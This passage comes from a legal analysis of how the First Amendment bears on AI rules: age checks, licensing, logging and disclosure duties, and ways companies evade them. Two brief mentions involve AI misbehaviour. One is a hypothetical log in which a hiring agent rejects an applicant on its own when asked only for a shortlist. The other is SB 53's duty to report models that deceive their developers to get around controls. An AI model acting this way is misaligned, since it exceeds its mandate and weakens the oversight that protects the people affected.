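This version would spare the swimsuit shop and the shirtless governors. It would resemble the law that the state supreme court upheld in *Casillas*, and a company with good filters would not owe a huge sum for one failure. The court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny to this version, but it will probably do the same to the law as written. The main drawback is slower enforcement, because investigators would need the company's test results and complaint records to prove recklessness. The first victims of a new tool might recover nothing. Companies might also continue to block consensual images, because their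 software can't easily verify consent.

The legislature could also make the people who create the images liable. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5310* (2026), would make it a crime to create, possess or share nudified images without consent. That would put the blame on the person most responsible, but it would not help the many victims who never learn who made the images.

Alternatively, Minnesota could write a true design rule: "A service that makes realistic changes to photographs of people must refuse to change any photograph until the person shown in it has agreed through an account of their own." An inspector could check compliance by uploading a picture of a colleague who hasn't agreed and asking the tool to add a hat. Nobody would have to judge whether an image was sexual, or try to generate an illegal image of a child to see whether a filter worked. The rule would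 also be content-neutral, because it would apply regardless of what the altered image showed.

But this version would restrict far more speech. Nobody could use such a service to put a governor in a sumo ring, because the governor would refuse permission, or to restore a photograph of a dead grandparent, who can't give it. The service would also have to collect sensitive data about everyone it checked in order to match faces to accounts. A court could well decide that the rule burdens substantially more speech than necessary and strike it down even under intermediate scrutiny. The output rule would face a harder test but have a better chance of surviving, because it forbids little except the images that cause the harm.

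## Controlling who may use or release a system

A legislature can restrict who gets a function instead of banning it. It can make companies check users' ages, reserve dangerous functions for vetted users, or require official permission before a company releases a model. These requirements look like design rules because an inspector can often check compliance without reading the system's replies. But they can also keep people from a great deal of lawful speech.

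### Why Texas could check ages on pornography sites

In 2023 Texas required certain commercial websites with sexual material to verify that their visitors were at least 18. The pornography industry sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025). According to the syllabus, the result depended on the kind of speech involved. A state may keep minors, but not adults, from seeing sexual material that is obscene only for minors.

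Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the power to keep material from minors includes the ordinary means of doing so, and most states already require proof of age when someone buys such material in person. Adults have a right to see it, and having to identify themselves burdens that right. But Route Fifty's *Supreme Court upholds Texas online age verification law* (2025) quotes Thomas as writing that "adults have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". He considered the burden incidental to restricting speech that minors had no right to receive, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, it didn't matter that other methods might protect children better.

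Thomas worried that strict scrutiny would endanger even ID checks in shops. Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues would have applied it anyway, according to the ABA Journal. The Court had used strict scrutiny in 1997 and 2004 against federal laws on sexual material online. The Congressional Research Service explains that those laws prohibited the material and offered age checks only as a defense, whereas Texas must prove that a site failed to check ages.

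### Age checks for chatbots

*Paxton* doesn't apply easily to a general chatbot, because minors have a right to most of what it writes. They may read about algebra, religion or the causes of a war, and under *Brown*, the 2011 video-game case, they may buy violent games. A state that bars minors from such a chatbot directly restricts protected speech, so the burden on adults who must identify themselves is not incidental to keeping minors from unprotected speech.

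Thayer reads the case more broadly. He points out that Thomas also mentioned age checks for alcohol, tattoos, handgun licenses and marriage, and suggests that a state could treat a chatbot's age check as an ordinary means of protecting child consumers from unfair practices. He also thinks users need anonymity less with a machine, since neighbors won't ostracize them for what they ask. That seems too optimistic, because a person asking about an abortion or a drug habit may well care whether the company knows their name.

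Justice Brett Kavanaugh joined the six-justice majority in *Paxton*. Less than two months later, he wrote that the challengers to Mississippi's parental-consent law for social media would probably succeed, although he agreed to leave the law in force for now. So at least one justice in the majority doesn't think *Paxton* settles the matter for sites that carry mostly lawful speech.

The best-known federal bill on the subject has become narrower. As introduced in October 2025, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would have required every chatbot user to open an account and prove their age. In the version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate in May 2026, those duties apply only to "AI companions", and minors are barred only from companions. The committee had approved the bill unanimously, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*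 (2026), published by the senator's office.

The revised bill would require a company to freeze each existing companion account until it confirmed that the user was an adult. The company could rely on an identity document, or on age information from a bank, an app store or the maker of the device's operating system, but not on a birth date typed in by the user. It would have to check again periodically. Each violation could cost $250,000.

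The revision lets teenagers keep using chatbots for homework help, but it makes the bill's scope depend on output. The bill defines a companion as a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. The chatbot must also show lasting affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or keep up a persona that it presents as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity. A general assistant might qualify if a lonely 16-year-old confided in it every night. An inspector would have to read the conversations to find out, so the age check, a design duty, would apply only after someone had judged the replies. A company could argue that this makes the bill content-based. The government could answer that the definition describes a form of expression and not a subject, as Florida successfully argued for social media.

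New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2026, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) opposes blanket bans and age verification as ineffective ideas left over from social media, and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. A recent decision about Ohio suggests that parental controls would also help in court.

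### How Ohio's parental-consent law survived

Ohio's law, passed in 2023, requires social media companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before entering a contract with a child under 16, including the terms a user accepts when opening an account. Without consent, the company must refuse access. A trial judge struck down the law in 2025, but the Sixth Circuit reversed that ruling on June 18, 2026, in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. The three judges wrote three opinions.

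Judge Eric Clay agreed with the challengers that the law burdened the platforms' own speech. He also agreed that it was content-based, because officials must consider each site's subject matter and because the law exempts comments on established news sites. He therefore applied strict scrutiny, but held that the law satisfied it.

Ohio's interest was children's welfare, which courts have long considered compelling. Clay distinguished *Brown* because California had restricted a type of content, while Ohio's law doesn't restrict what a child may see once a parent agrees. He described the harm as unsupervised use, under contracts that let companies profit from children's attention and data. If that is the harm, a parent's involvement reduces it directly. NetChoice proposed a less restrictive alternative, telling parents about existing tools, but Clay thought parents couldn't use a platform's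 tools if they didn't know their child was on the platform. He also read the law to allow a company to avoid penalties by no longer requiring a contract.

NetChoice lost partly because Clay and Judge Alice Batchelder held that it could not assert the rights of its members' young users. They reasoned that the companies earn so much from those users that the companies' interests conflict with theirs. The main free-speech objection to a consent rule, that it keeps teenagers from reading and speaking, was therefore not properly before the court. Batchelder voted for Ohio because NetChoice had not supplied the record that *Moody* requires for a facial challenge, so Clay spoke only for himself on strict scrutiny.

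Judge Kevin Ritz dissented. He thought that NetChoice could speak for young users and that the law failed under *Brown*. Calvert (2026) agrees with Ritz in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objecting that *Brown* required proof that the speech caused harm, while Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection". Clay acknowledged that much of the evidence shows only correlation. Evidence about companion chatbots is even newer, so a state could struggle before a judge who reads *Brown* as Calvert does.

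Clay's reasoning would support a law that let parents decide whether a child may use a chatbot. It gives much less support to the GUARD Act, which has no exception for parental consent and so can't be defended as a way of involving parents. A chatbot company might have trouble asserting children's rights in the Sixth Circuit, though Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' rights in *Garcia*. A teenager could always sue on their own behalf.

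### Vetted access to dangerous functions

Age is a crude test for who should have access to a function that could help someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital's network, and AI companies have begun to ask for better evidence. OpenAI described one program of this kind, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, when it released its GPT-5 model in August 2025.

To qualify, an applicant had to belong to a well-known institution that does life-science research, have a clean record under OpenAI's usage policies, and propose legitimate work that met biosafety and biosecurity norms. Approved researchers got detailed answers to "dual-use" questions, where the answer could help with either medicine or weapons, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons themselves. OpenAI's software also monitored conversations about biology and flagged suspicious accounts for review. The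 company could suspend researchers who strayed from their stated purpose or whose accounts someone else seemed to be using.

Trusted Access for Cyber, a cybersecurity program, followed in February 2026. It was easier to join because individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team. Members could do more security work without refusals, but still could not use the model to create malware for attacks or to probe systems without authorization.

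None of this raises a First Amendment problem while companies do it voluntarily, because the amendment restricts only governments. A researcher whom OpenAI refuses can complain to the company or use another model. OpenAI could even argue that the First Amendment protects its choice about whom to answer.

If a state ordered the same restriction on access, both the company and its users would object. The state would have to define who counts as a legitimate researcher, and a rule that favored well-known institutions would shut out independent scientists and many journalists. *Lamont*, the case about communist mail, would be an unfavorable precedent for the state. Federal law already requires vetting for people who handle anthrax and other dangerous pathogens, but not for those who only read about them.

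The state would have a better case on cybersecurity if it restricted only tools that attack computers by themselves. Such a tool, like the DVD-decryption program DeCSS, works regardless of what its user thinks or learns, whereas an answer explaining how to culture a virus has its effect by informing a reader.

### Prior restraint and its safeguards

Requiring official permission before release raises the problem of prior restraint. If the state punishes a publication afterward, the public has at least seen it and a court can judge it. Under a licensing system, the public cannot see it until an official approves it, and delay can suppress it as effectively as refusal.

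Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. An order against publishing particular information is a "classic" prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect a scheme for classifying AI research, modeled on the secrecy rules for nuclear science, to face that test. They treat a licensing system for models as an "administrative" prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has the right procedures.

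The main source for those procedures is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required exhibitors to submit films to a board of censors, and a Baltimore exhibitor showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the system gave him too little protection. Under the ruling, a censor has a short, fixed time to either grant the license or go to court. The censor must prove to the court that the film is unprotected, and the court must rule promptly. Other decisions require clear standards, so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike.

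The Court requires fewer procedural safeguards when a permit rule is content-neutral. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit requirement for large events in city parks. The city needed adequate standards, and courts had to be able to review its refusals effectively, but the city didn't have to start a lawsuit each time it refused a permit.

### Bernstein and the encryption license

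The closest precedent for licensing AI software concerns encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code and a paper about it. The government classed encryption software as a munition that nobody could export without a license, and posting it on the internet could count as exporting it. Bernstein said he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm" or discuss it at conferences.

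In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein, holding that the export licensing rules, as applied to source code, were a prior restraint without adequate safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred the application to the President. Applicants who were refused could not get meaningful review in court.

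The ruling lasted less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government loosened its export rules and that panel never decided the case. Mark and Scher write that the government withdrew the case, but they omit the court's withdrawal of the opinion. No court has to follow the opinion, though lawyers can still borrow its reasoning, and its list of defects can help anyone drafting a license.

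### Licensing AI models

Mark and Scher's 2025 paper examines a system in which a developer would need approval to train a dangerous model, release its weights or sell access to it. They draw on the agencies that certify aircraft, approve drugs and license nuclear reactors. Before development begins, the developer would have to make a "safety case", an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe. They think the system would be constitutional, partly because it has procedural safeguards.

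Mark and Scher write that companies should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that the models are "aligned and safe". As a legal standard, that would be nearly as open-ended as the one in *Bernstein*, since researchers disagree about how to show that a model is aligned. A statute would need to name the tests and the scores that lead to refusal. It would also need to set a deadline for the government's decision, and Mark and Scher worry that agencies may be too slow for AI.

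The burden of proof is harder to fix, because a safety case requires the developer to prove safety, while *Freedman* requires the government to prove that it may suppress the speech. Aircraft makers accept the burden of proving safety because an airplane isn't speech. If a court treated a model's release as speech and the license as content-based, the agency might have to approve the model or sue within a few weeks. That would protect developers from delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

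In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain highly capable models it judged unsafe, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill's text had not yet been published. A right to sue would cure one of the defects identified in *Bernstein*, but *Freedman* would require the government to go to court first.

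Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

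This plan acts mostly at an earlier stage than the Senate's, which makes it easier to defend. A training run mainly gives instructions to computers, and nobody learns anything from the model until it is finished. The waiting period seems the safest part, because it has a fixed length and limits how a company uses its own model internally, without necessarily delaying the public's access. Blocking a training run is harder to defend, because it would deprive future users of everything the model might have written, and a developer could compare it to Minnesota's tax on newspaper ink. The law would need to define "risky" by test results or technical features, and give the company a quick decision and hearing.

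### Is a capability test content-neutral?

Whether the full *Freedman* safeguards apply may depend on the licensing criteria. A license requirement for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power is content-neutral, though computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A test of whether an AI agent can break into a protected network is probably content-neutral too, since the examiner checks whether the attack worked.

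A test of whether a model can explain how to make a nerve agent is different, because the examiner reads the answers and fails the model for conveying accurate information on a forbidden subject. The state could cite *City of Austin* and argue that it reads the answers only to measure a capability. But the city in that case read signs to learn where the advertised business was, while here the state separates models by the information they convey. The state could also say that it wants to prevent deaths and doesn't object to any idea, but under *Reed* a good motive doesn't make a content-based rule neutral.

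*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) supports this reading and suggests that such a license could survive. Activists wanted to teach two groups on the US terrorism list how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully, but a federal law banned giving such groups expert advice. The government said the law regulated conduct, but the Supreme Court disagreed because whether the activists could speak depended on whether they would be passing on specialized knowledge. The Court applied a more demanding test and upheld the law anyway, giving considerable weight to the government's judgment about national security.

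The government has a stronger case for restricting instructions for a chemical weapon than for restricting lessons in peaceful negotiation. But refusing to license a model would also block its answers about everything else. The government would burden far less speech if it licensed the model on the condition that only vetted users could get the dangerous answers. This wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't control who uses it after release.

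## Duties to log, test and disclose

Instead of licensing AI models, a legislature can let companies release them and demand information. Legislators often call this transparency, a word that covers five duties: keeping records, giving them to an official, publishing facts, publishing an opinion about risk, and displaying a warning that the state wrote. All five are usually design rules, but all except record-keeping force the company to communicate something. Courts have blocked several laws for that reason.

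| Duty | Example | Likely First Amendment test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records | A hiring tool logs each rejection | A rational reason is probably enough |
| Give records to an official | A developer reports a safety incident to a state agency | Intermediate scrutiny or less, if the report is factual |
| Publish facts | A developer lists the sources of its training data | Intermediate scrutiny or less |
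| Publish a risk opinion | A company explains how its product might harm children | Often strict scrutiny |
| Display a state-written warning | An app tells teenagers that it may harm their mental health | Intermediate or strict scrutiny, unless the warning is factual and uncontroversial |

The table lists duties from the lowest free-speech risk to the highest. A company that keeps a private log discloses nothing, and one that files a factual report with an agency informs only officials. Publishing a fact informs customers too, but doesn't require the company to take a position. A duty to give an opinion does require that, though the company can choose its own words. With a required warning, the state chooses the words, and the company may think they are wrong. The order is approximate, since a warning that a toy contains lead would be easier to defend than a required essay on whether the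 toy corrupts children.

A duty to run safety tests carries little free-speech risk by itself, because a company can test a model without telling anyone the result. The problem arises when the law dictates what the company must say.

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to log

The most detailed logging duty for AI is in Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems are mainly those that make or support sensitive decisions, for example about jobs, credit or policing, and those that form part of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An ordinary chatbot usually belongs to neither group.

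The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the duty until December 2, 2027 for systems that affect sensitive decisions, and until August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products.

For most systems, the article states the purposes the logs must serve and lets the company choose what to record. The logs must help identify situations in which the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially since its assessment. They must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the business using it monitor how it operates. Only systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits have a minimum list of what to log: when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

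Providers of AI systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law, especially one on data protection, provides otherwise, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Businesses that use the systems have the same minimum, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*. In a regulatory inquiry, the provider must give the authorities access to the logs, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*.

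### A log entry for one action

Suppose a recruiter asks an AI agent to produce a shortlist, and the agent rejects an applicant. A useful log entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | December 6, 2027, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Task and step | Task 8841, step 17 |
| Software | Screening model 4.1, system instructions version 12 |
| Instruction | Recruiter R-07 asked for the ten best applicants |
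| Input | Application A-2291, as submitted on December 1 |
| Previous step | Agent gave the application 41 points out of 100 |
| Action | Agent changed the status from "under review" to "rejected" |
| Result | Change succeeded; the system emailed the applicant at 14:03:24 |
| Human approval | None requested |

An investigator could tell from this entry that the agent rejected the applicant by itself, although the recruiter had asked only for a shortlist. The entry also identifies the software version. If the company still has that version, the investigator could resubmit the job application to it with a different name or age and see whether the score changes.

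The log entry doesn't give a reason for the application's score of 41. It also doesn't show whether the recruiter knew that the agent could reject people or had time to check its work. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't capture such failures of delegation and oversight. Recording who had the authority to approve a rejection, and whether they opened the application, would supply some of the missing information. It would also let an employer monitor its recruiters more closely.

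An American company would struggle to argue that keeping this record burdens its speech, because the record describes what a machine did and the company doesn't have to disclose it.

### Zauderer and its limits

The leading case on laws that require companies to tell the public something is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about his own service.

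According to the Congressional Research Service, the test from the case allows a state to require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its goods or services if the disclosure reasonably relates to a sufficient state interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. A commercial disclosure that doesn't qualify faces intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about an electric company's advertising. The state must then show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. If the disclosure isn't commercial speech, strict scrutiny is likely.

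*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018) limits *Zauderer*. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The notice was true, but the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The Court also rejected a requirement that unlicensed centers disclose that they had no license, because California had not shown a need for it and the notice would have had to appear in 13 languages in some places.

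A controversial subject doesn't always make a disclosure controversial. The Second Circuit wrote that a platform's moderation policies might be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not." The Eleventh Circuit accepted a Florida duty to publish moderation standards, but thought that requiring a detailed explanation for every removal was unduly burdensome, because platforms remove millions of posts a day. The Supreme Court later vacated that decision for other reasons. By the same reasoning, a state could probably make a chatbot company publish its policy on refusing requests, but probably couldn't make it justify each refusal.

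### California's reports on harm and moderation

California has twice lost in the Ninth Circuit after asking companies for judgments as well as facts. Its Age-Appropriate Design Code required businesses to assess whether the design of their services could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content. Businesses had to give the assessment to the attorney general on request but did not have to publish it.

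In August 2024 the court held that requiring these reports probably violated the First Amendment. It applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to "opine on" the risk to children from content that mostly came from other people. The court contrasted this with duties to collect, keep and disclose purely factual information. It also thought California could have protected children by encouraging voluntary filters, educating families or enforcing existing criminal laws. The court ruled this way even though the reports would not be public, so requiring companies to give officials a confidential opinion can be legally riskier than requiring them to publish facts.

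Less than three weeks later, the Ninth Circuit decided *X Corp. v. Bonta*, about AB 587, a law that required social media companies to send the state their terms of service and their policies on categories such as hate speech, disinformation and harassment. The trial court had treated the terms of service as commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit disagreed about the category reports, because they would reveal whether a company believed those categories should be defined and banned. It reversed the trial court on September 4, 2024, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had filed a brief against the law. The court suggested a narrower duty to disclose whether a company moderates a category, without having to define it. California later settled and agreed not to enforce the category reporting requirement.

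These rulings apply only partly to AI. A social network that assesses harmful posts is giving its opinion of what other people say. A chatbot company that assesses harmful replies is describing its own product, so its report looks more like commercial speech. But a duty to report how a chatbot handles "disinformation" would still make the company take a position on a political question.

The Ninth Circuit was more lenient in August 2025 about reports on prescription drugs. Oregon requires manufacturers to report to a state agency when the price of an expensive drug rises by 10 percent or more in a year. They must explain the increase and supply figures such as revenue and profit. The court held in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (Koh, 2025) that these reports were commercial speech and that the law survived intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented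 on the required explanation but agreed that Oregon could demand several of the figures, including prices and sales revenue.

*What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, from the legal newsletter Part of the Appeal, interprets *Stolfi* to mean that courts in the Ninth Circuit apply strict scrutiny to a requirement to report to the government only if it compels a political or ideological statement. The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*.

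On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on the drug companies' challenge. Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge*, considers the request a sign that the justices are thinking about taking the case.

In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit paused a California law requiring companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025). It did not pause a companion law on greenhouse gas emissions. In *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*, FBT Gibbons infers that the judges were more concerned about narrative reports than about measured quantities. The order was temporary, but an AI law that requires test scores would benefit if courts drew the same distinction.

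### State-written warnings

Mandatory warnings have done badly in court. Texas required some pornography sites to display health warnings about pornography and a mental health hotline number. The Fifth Circuit treated the warnings as commercial speech but refused to apply the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because experts and studies disagreed about the health effects. It held that the warnings failed intermediate scrutiny, partly because Texas had not shown that a public information campaign would be ineffective.

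Colorado required social media companies to tell minors how social media affects their health and developing brains. A federal judge blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, according to Mealey's *Colo. Federal Judge Grants NetChoice Injunctive Relief In Social Media Law Dispute* (2025). The judge applied strict scrutiny because the companies would have had to express opinions on disputed social and scientific questions. Colorado could have given minors the information itself instead of requiring the companies to do so.

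New York wrote its own warning, which cites the Surgeon General for the claim that heavy use of social media may be associated with significant mental health harms. NetChoice sued on November 13, 2026 (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*), and has also challenged labels in California and Minnesota. After *NIFLA*, the truth of a statement isn't enough to bring it under *Zauderer*, so New York would need to show more than that the Surgeon General issued the warning it cites.

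A notice that a chatbot is AI, like the one in California's SB 243, is much safer legally because nobody seriously disputes that fact. A label saying that companion chatbots damage teenagers' mental health would face the same objections as the social media labels, and the evidence for it is newer and more limited.

### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

California's AB 2013 tests whether a state can make AI developers publish facts about how they built a model. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including who supplied the data, roughly how many data points it contains, when the developer collected it, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material.

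xAI sued in December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It argues that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without payment and is too vague. On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains the judge's reasoning. A law that makes a company speak directly to the public normally faces strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought these summaries probably were commercial, because they help people decide which AI model to use. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny.

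xAI said no consumer could usefully compare models from such information, a claim that Bernal thought strained credulity. It also argued that California wanted to target biased datasets, but he found that this idea came from a labor federation's advocacy, not from the statute. On trade secrets, xAI had described the industry in general terms without identifying anything distinctive about its own data. Still, Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on free speech, since neither side had developed the evidence on whether the law demands more than necessary.

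The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026). The court had not ruled by November 28, so the disclosure duty remained in force. The Knight Institute's brief supports relaxed review for laws that give the public accurate information about products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

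Forrest's question is hard for California to answer. If any fact that might interest a customer counts as commercial, the state could require a company to disclose a great deal about how it chooses its training data, including choices that reflect its opinions. But the summaries companies have published so far are broad. OpenAI's summary, for example, groups its data into sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. Disclosure this general seems unlikely to pressure a developer to change what its model says.

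### Safety frameworks and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, such as the risk that a model will help someone build a weapon that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must publish basic facts about it and summarize their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

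The duty to report incidents is the easiest part to defend. A developer that tells an agency that, for example, a loss of control over its model injured someone is reporting a fact about its own product, and *Stolfi* supports requiring such reports. Some incidents require more judgment, such as those in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls. SB 53 requires the developer to report the deception if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Engineers may disagree about when that has happened, but their disagreement isn't ideological.

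Basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, fit *Zauderer* well. The frameworks and risk summaries are harder to classify. A challenger would cite *X Corp.*, because the state has chosen a subject and asks developers to explain where they draw lines on it. They could add that experts disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, much as they disagree about the effects of pornography. California could answer that a company's safety policy is a fact about the company, as the Second Circuit said of moderation policies, and that the disclosures concern the danger of the company's own product.

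California's answer seems stronger, at least while *Stolfi* remains good law. A broad victory for xAI could change that. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear such a ruling would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, expects the courts to side with the state.

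Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring developers to disclose the name of each test, the model's score, the score at which they would delay release, and what they did when a model reached that score. Developers would not have to say whether they think the model's remaining risk is acceptable. But the public would lose their frank opinion of the model, which may be more informative than any score.

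### Conversation logs and privacy

The hiring log reveals little about anyone's private life, but a log of chatbot conversations can reveal an illness, an affair or a plan to leave an abusive husband. People who know their conversations are logged may avoid asking lawful questions. In a 2016 study, Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. It is less clear how much a logging law would deter chatbot users, since companies already store many conversations and people confide in chatbots anyway.

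Companies can be required to keep records for longer than users expect. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI over copyright, suspected that some users had deleted chats in which ChatGPT reproduced articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including deleted chats, which it normally erased within 30 days. The order did not cover business customers using ChatGPT Enterprise. The duty to save new chats ended that September, and the court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

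That order came from a lawsuit, but a logging statute could create the same problem on a larger scale. If a law makes a company keep conversations for three years, police can obtain them with a warrant, and lawyers in an unrelated divorce case might be able to get them too.

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits how officials can get the records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), hotels had to record their guests' details, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand, and refusing was a crime. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not challenged the duty to keep the records. An AI law could satisfy *Patel* by letting the company contest a demand before handing anything over. But that right to object belongs to the company, which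 may not fight very hard for its users.

Users might do better under the First Amendment if the state collected their conversations in bulk. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the attorney general the names of major donors. The state had collected thousands of names but rarely used them to investigate fraud. Bulk collection of chatbot logs would look similar, though *Bonta* concerned freedom of association, not the freedom to ask questions.

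A logging duty can also burden speech by making a company identify its users. Arkansas required social media platforms to give parents a dashboard showing how their children used the service. A trial court held this unduly burdensome even under *Zauderer*, because platforms would have had to collect every visitor's age and store the identity of every minor.

Recording an agent's actions but not the text of its conversations avoids much of this. But it would not help a parent like Megan Garcia, who needed to know what the chatbot had told her son. The selective duty in Adam's Law leaves fewer private records in storage, but a person or software has to read the conversations first.

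## How each kind of rule is evaded

A rule that courts uphold can still fail if it is easy to evade. Companies can follow its wording while defeating its purpose, users can bypass it, and providers beyond the law's reach can ignore it.

### Companies that comply on paper

Companies can evade a ban on a word by using a different one, as cigarette makers did. Since 2010, federal law has barred them from describing cigarettes as "light," a word that led smokers to think they were safer. Manufacturers kept selling the same cigarettes under color names, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold. The public health researchers Gregory Connolly and Hillel Alpert found that 92 percent of smokers could still easily identify their usual brand, and that sales of the former lights did not change. A social network could rename a banned feature just as easily. California's SB 976 avoids this problem by defining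 an addictive feed by the data it uses, whatever the company calls it.

A company can also change a product just enough to fall outside a rule's definition. After the Food and Drug Administration acted against Puff Bar's flavored e-cigarettes, the company returned to the market in 2021 with nicotine that it said did not come from tobacco. The agency's authority covered only products made or derived from tobacco until Congress extended it to nicotine from any source in 2022.

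Definitions leave similar gaps online. Louisiana's age-check law, which many states copied, applies only to sites where more than a third of the content is sexual. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), a study of Reddit, notes that the state laws don't cover Reddit, although it hosts sexually explicit forums. Reddit is exempt without having redesigned itself, but another site could add enough non-sexual material to fall below the threshold. A companion chatbot company could similarly try to use SB 243's exclusion for video-game bots. A romance game whose characters talked only about its story might qualify, and its players would then get no break reminders.

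Companies can get around a required default setting by pressing users to change it. European law requires websites to get consent before placing most tracking cookies, so the default is no tracking. R Street Institute's *Online safety laws could backfire in major ways* argues that the rule has changed little, because people click consent banners without reading them or get tricked into agreeing. Around the start of 2022, France's data protection authority fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse.

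A chatbot company required to keep memory off by default for teenagers could ask them at the start of every conversation whether to turn it on. A legislature could limit how often the company may ask and require that refusing be as easy as accepting. An inspector could check both with a test account. Adam's Law goes further for session limits by allowing only a parent to change them.

### Ambiguity and volume

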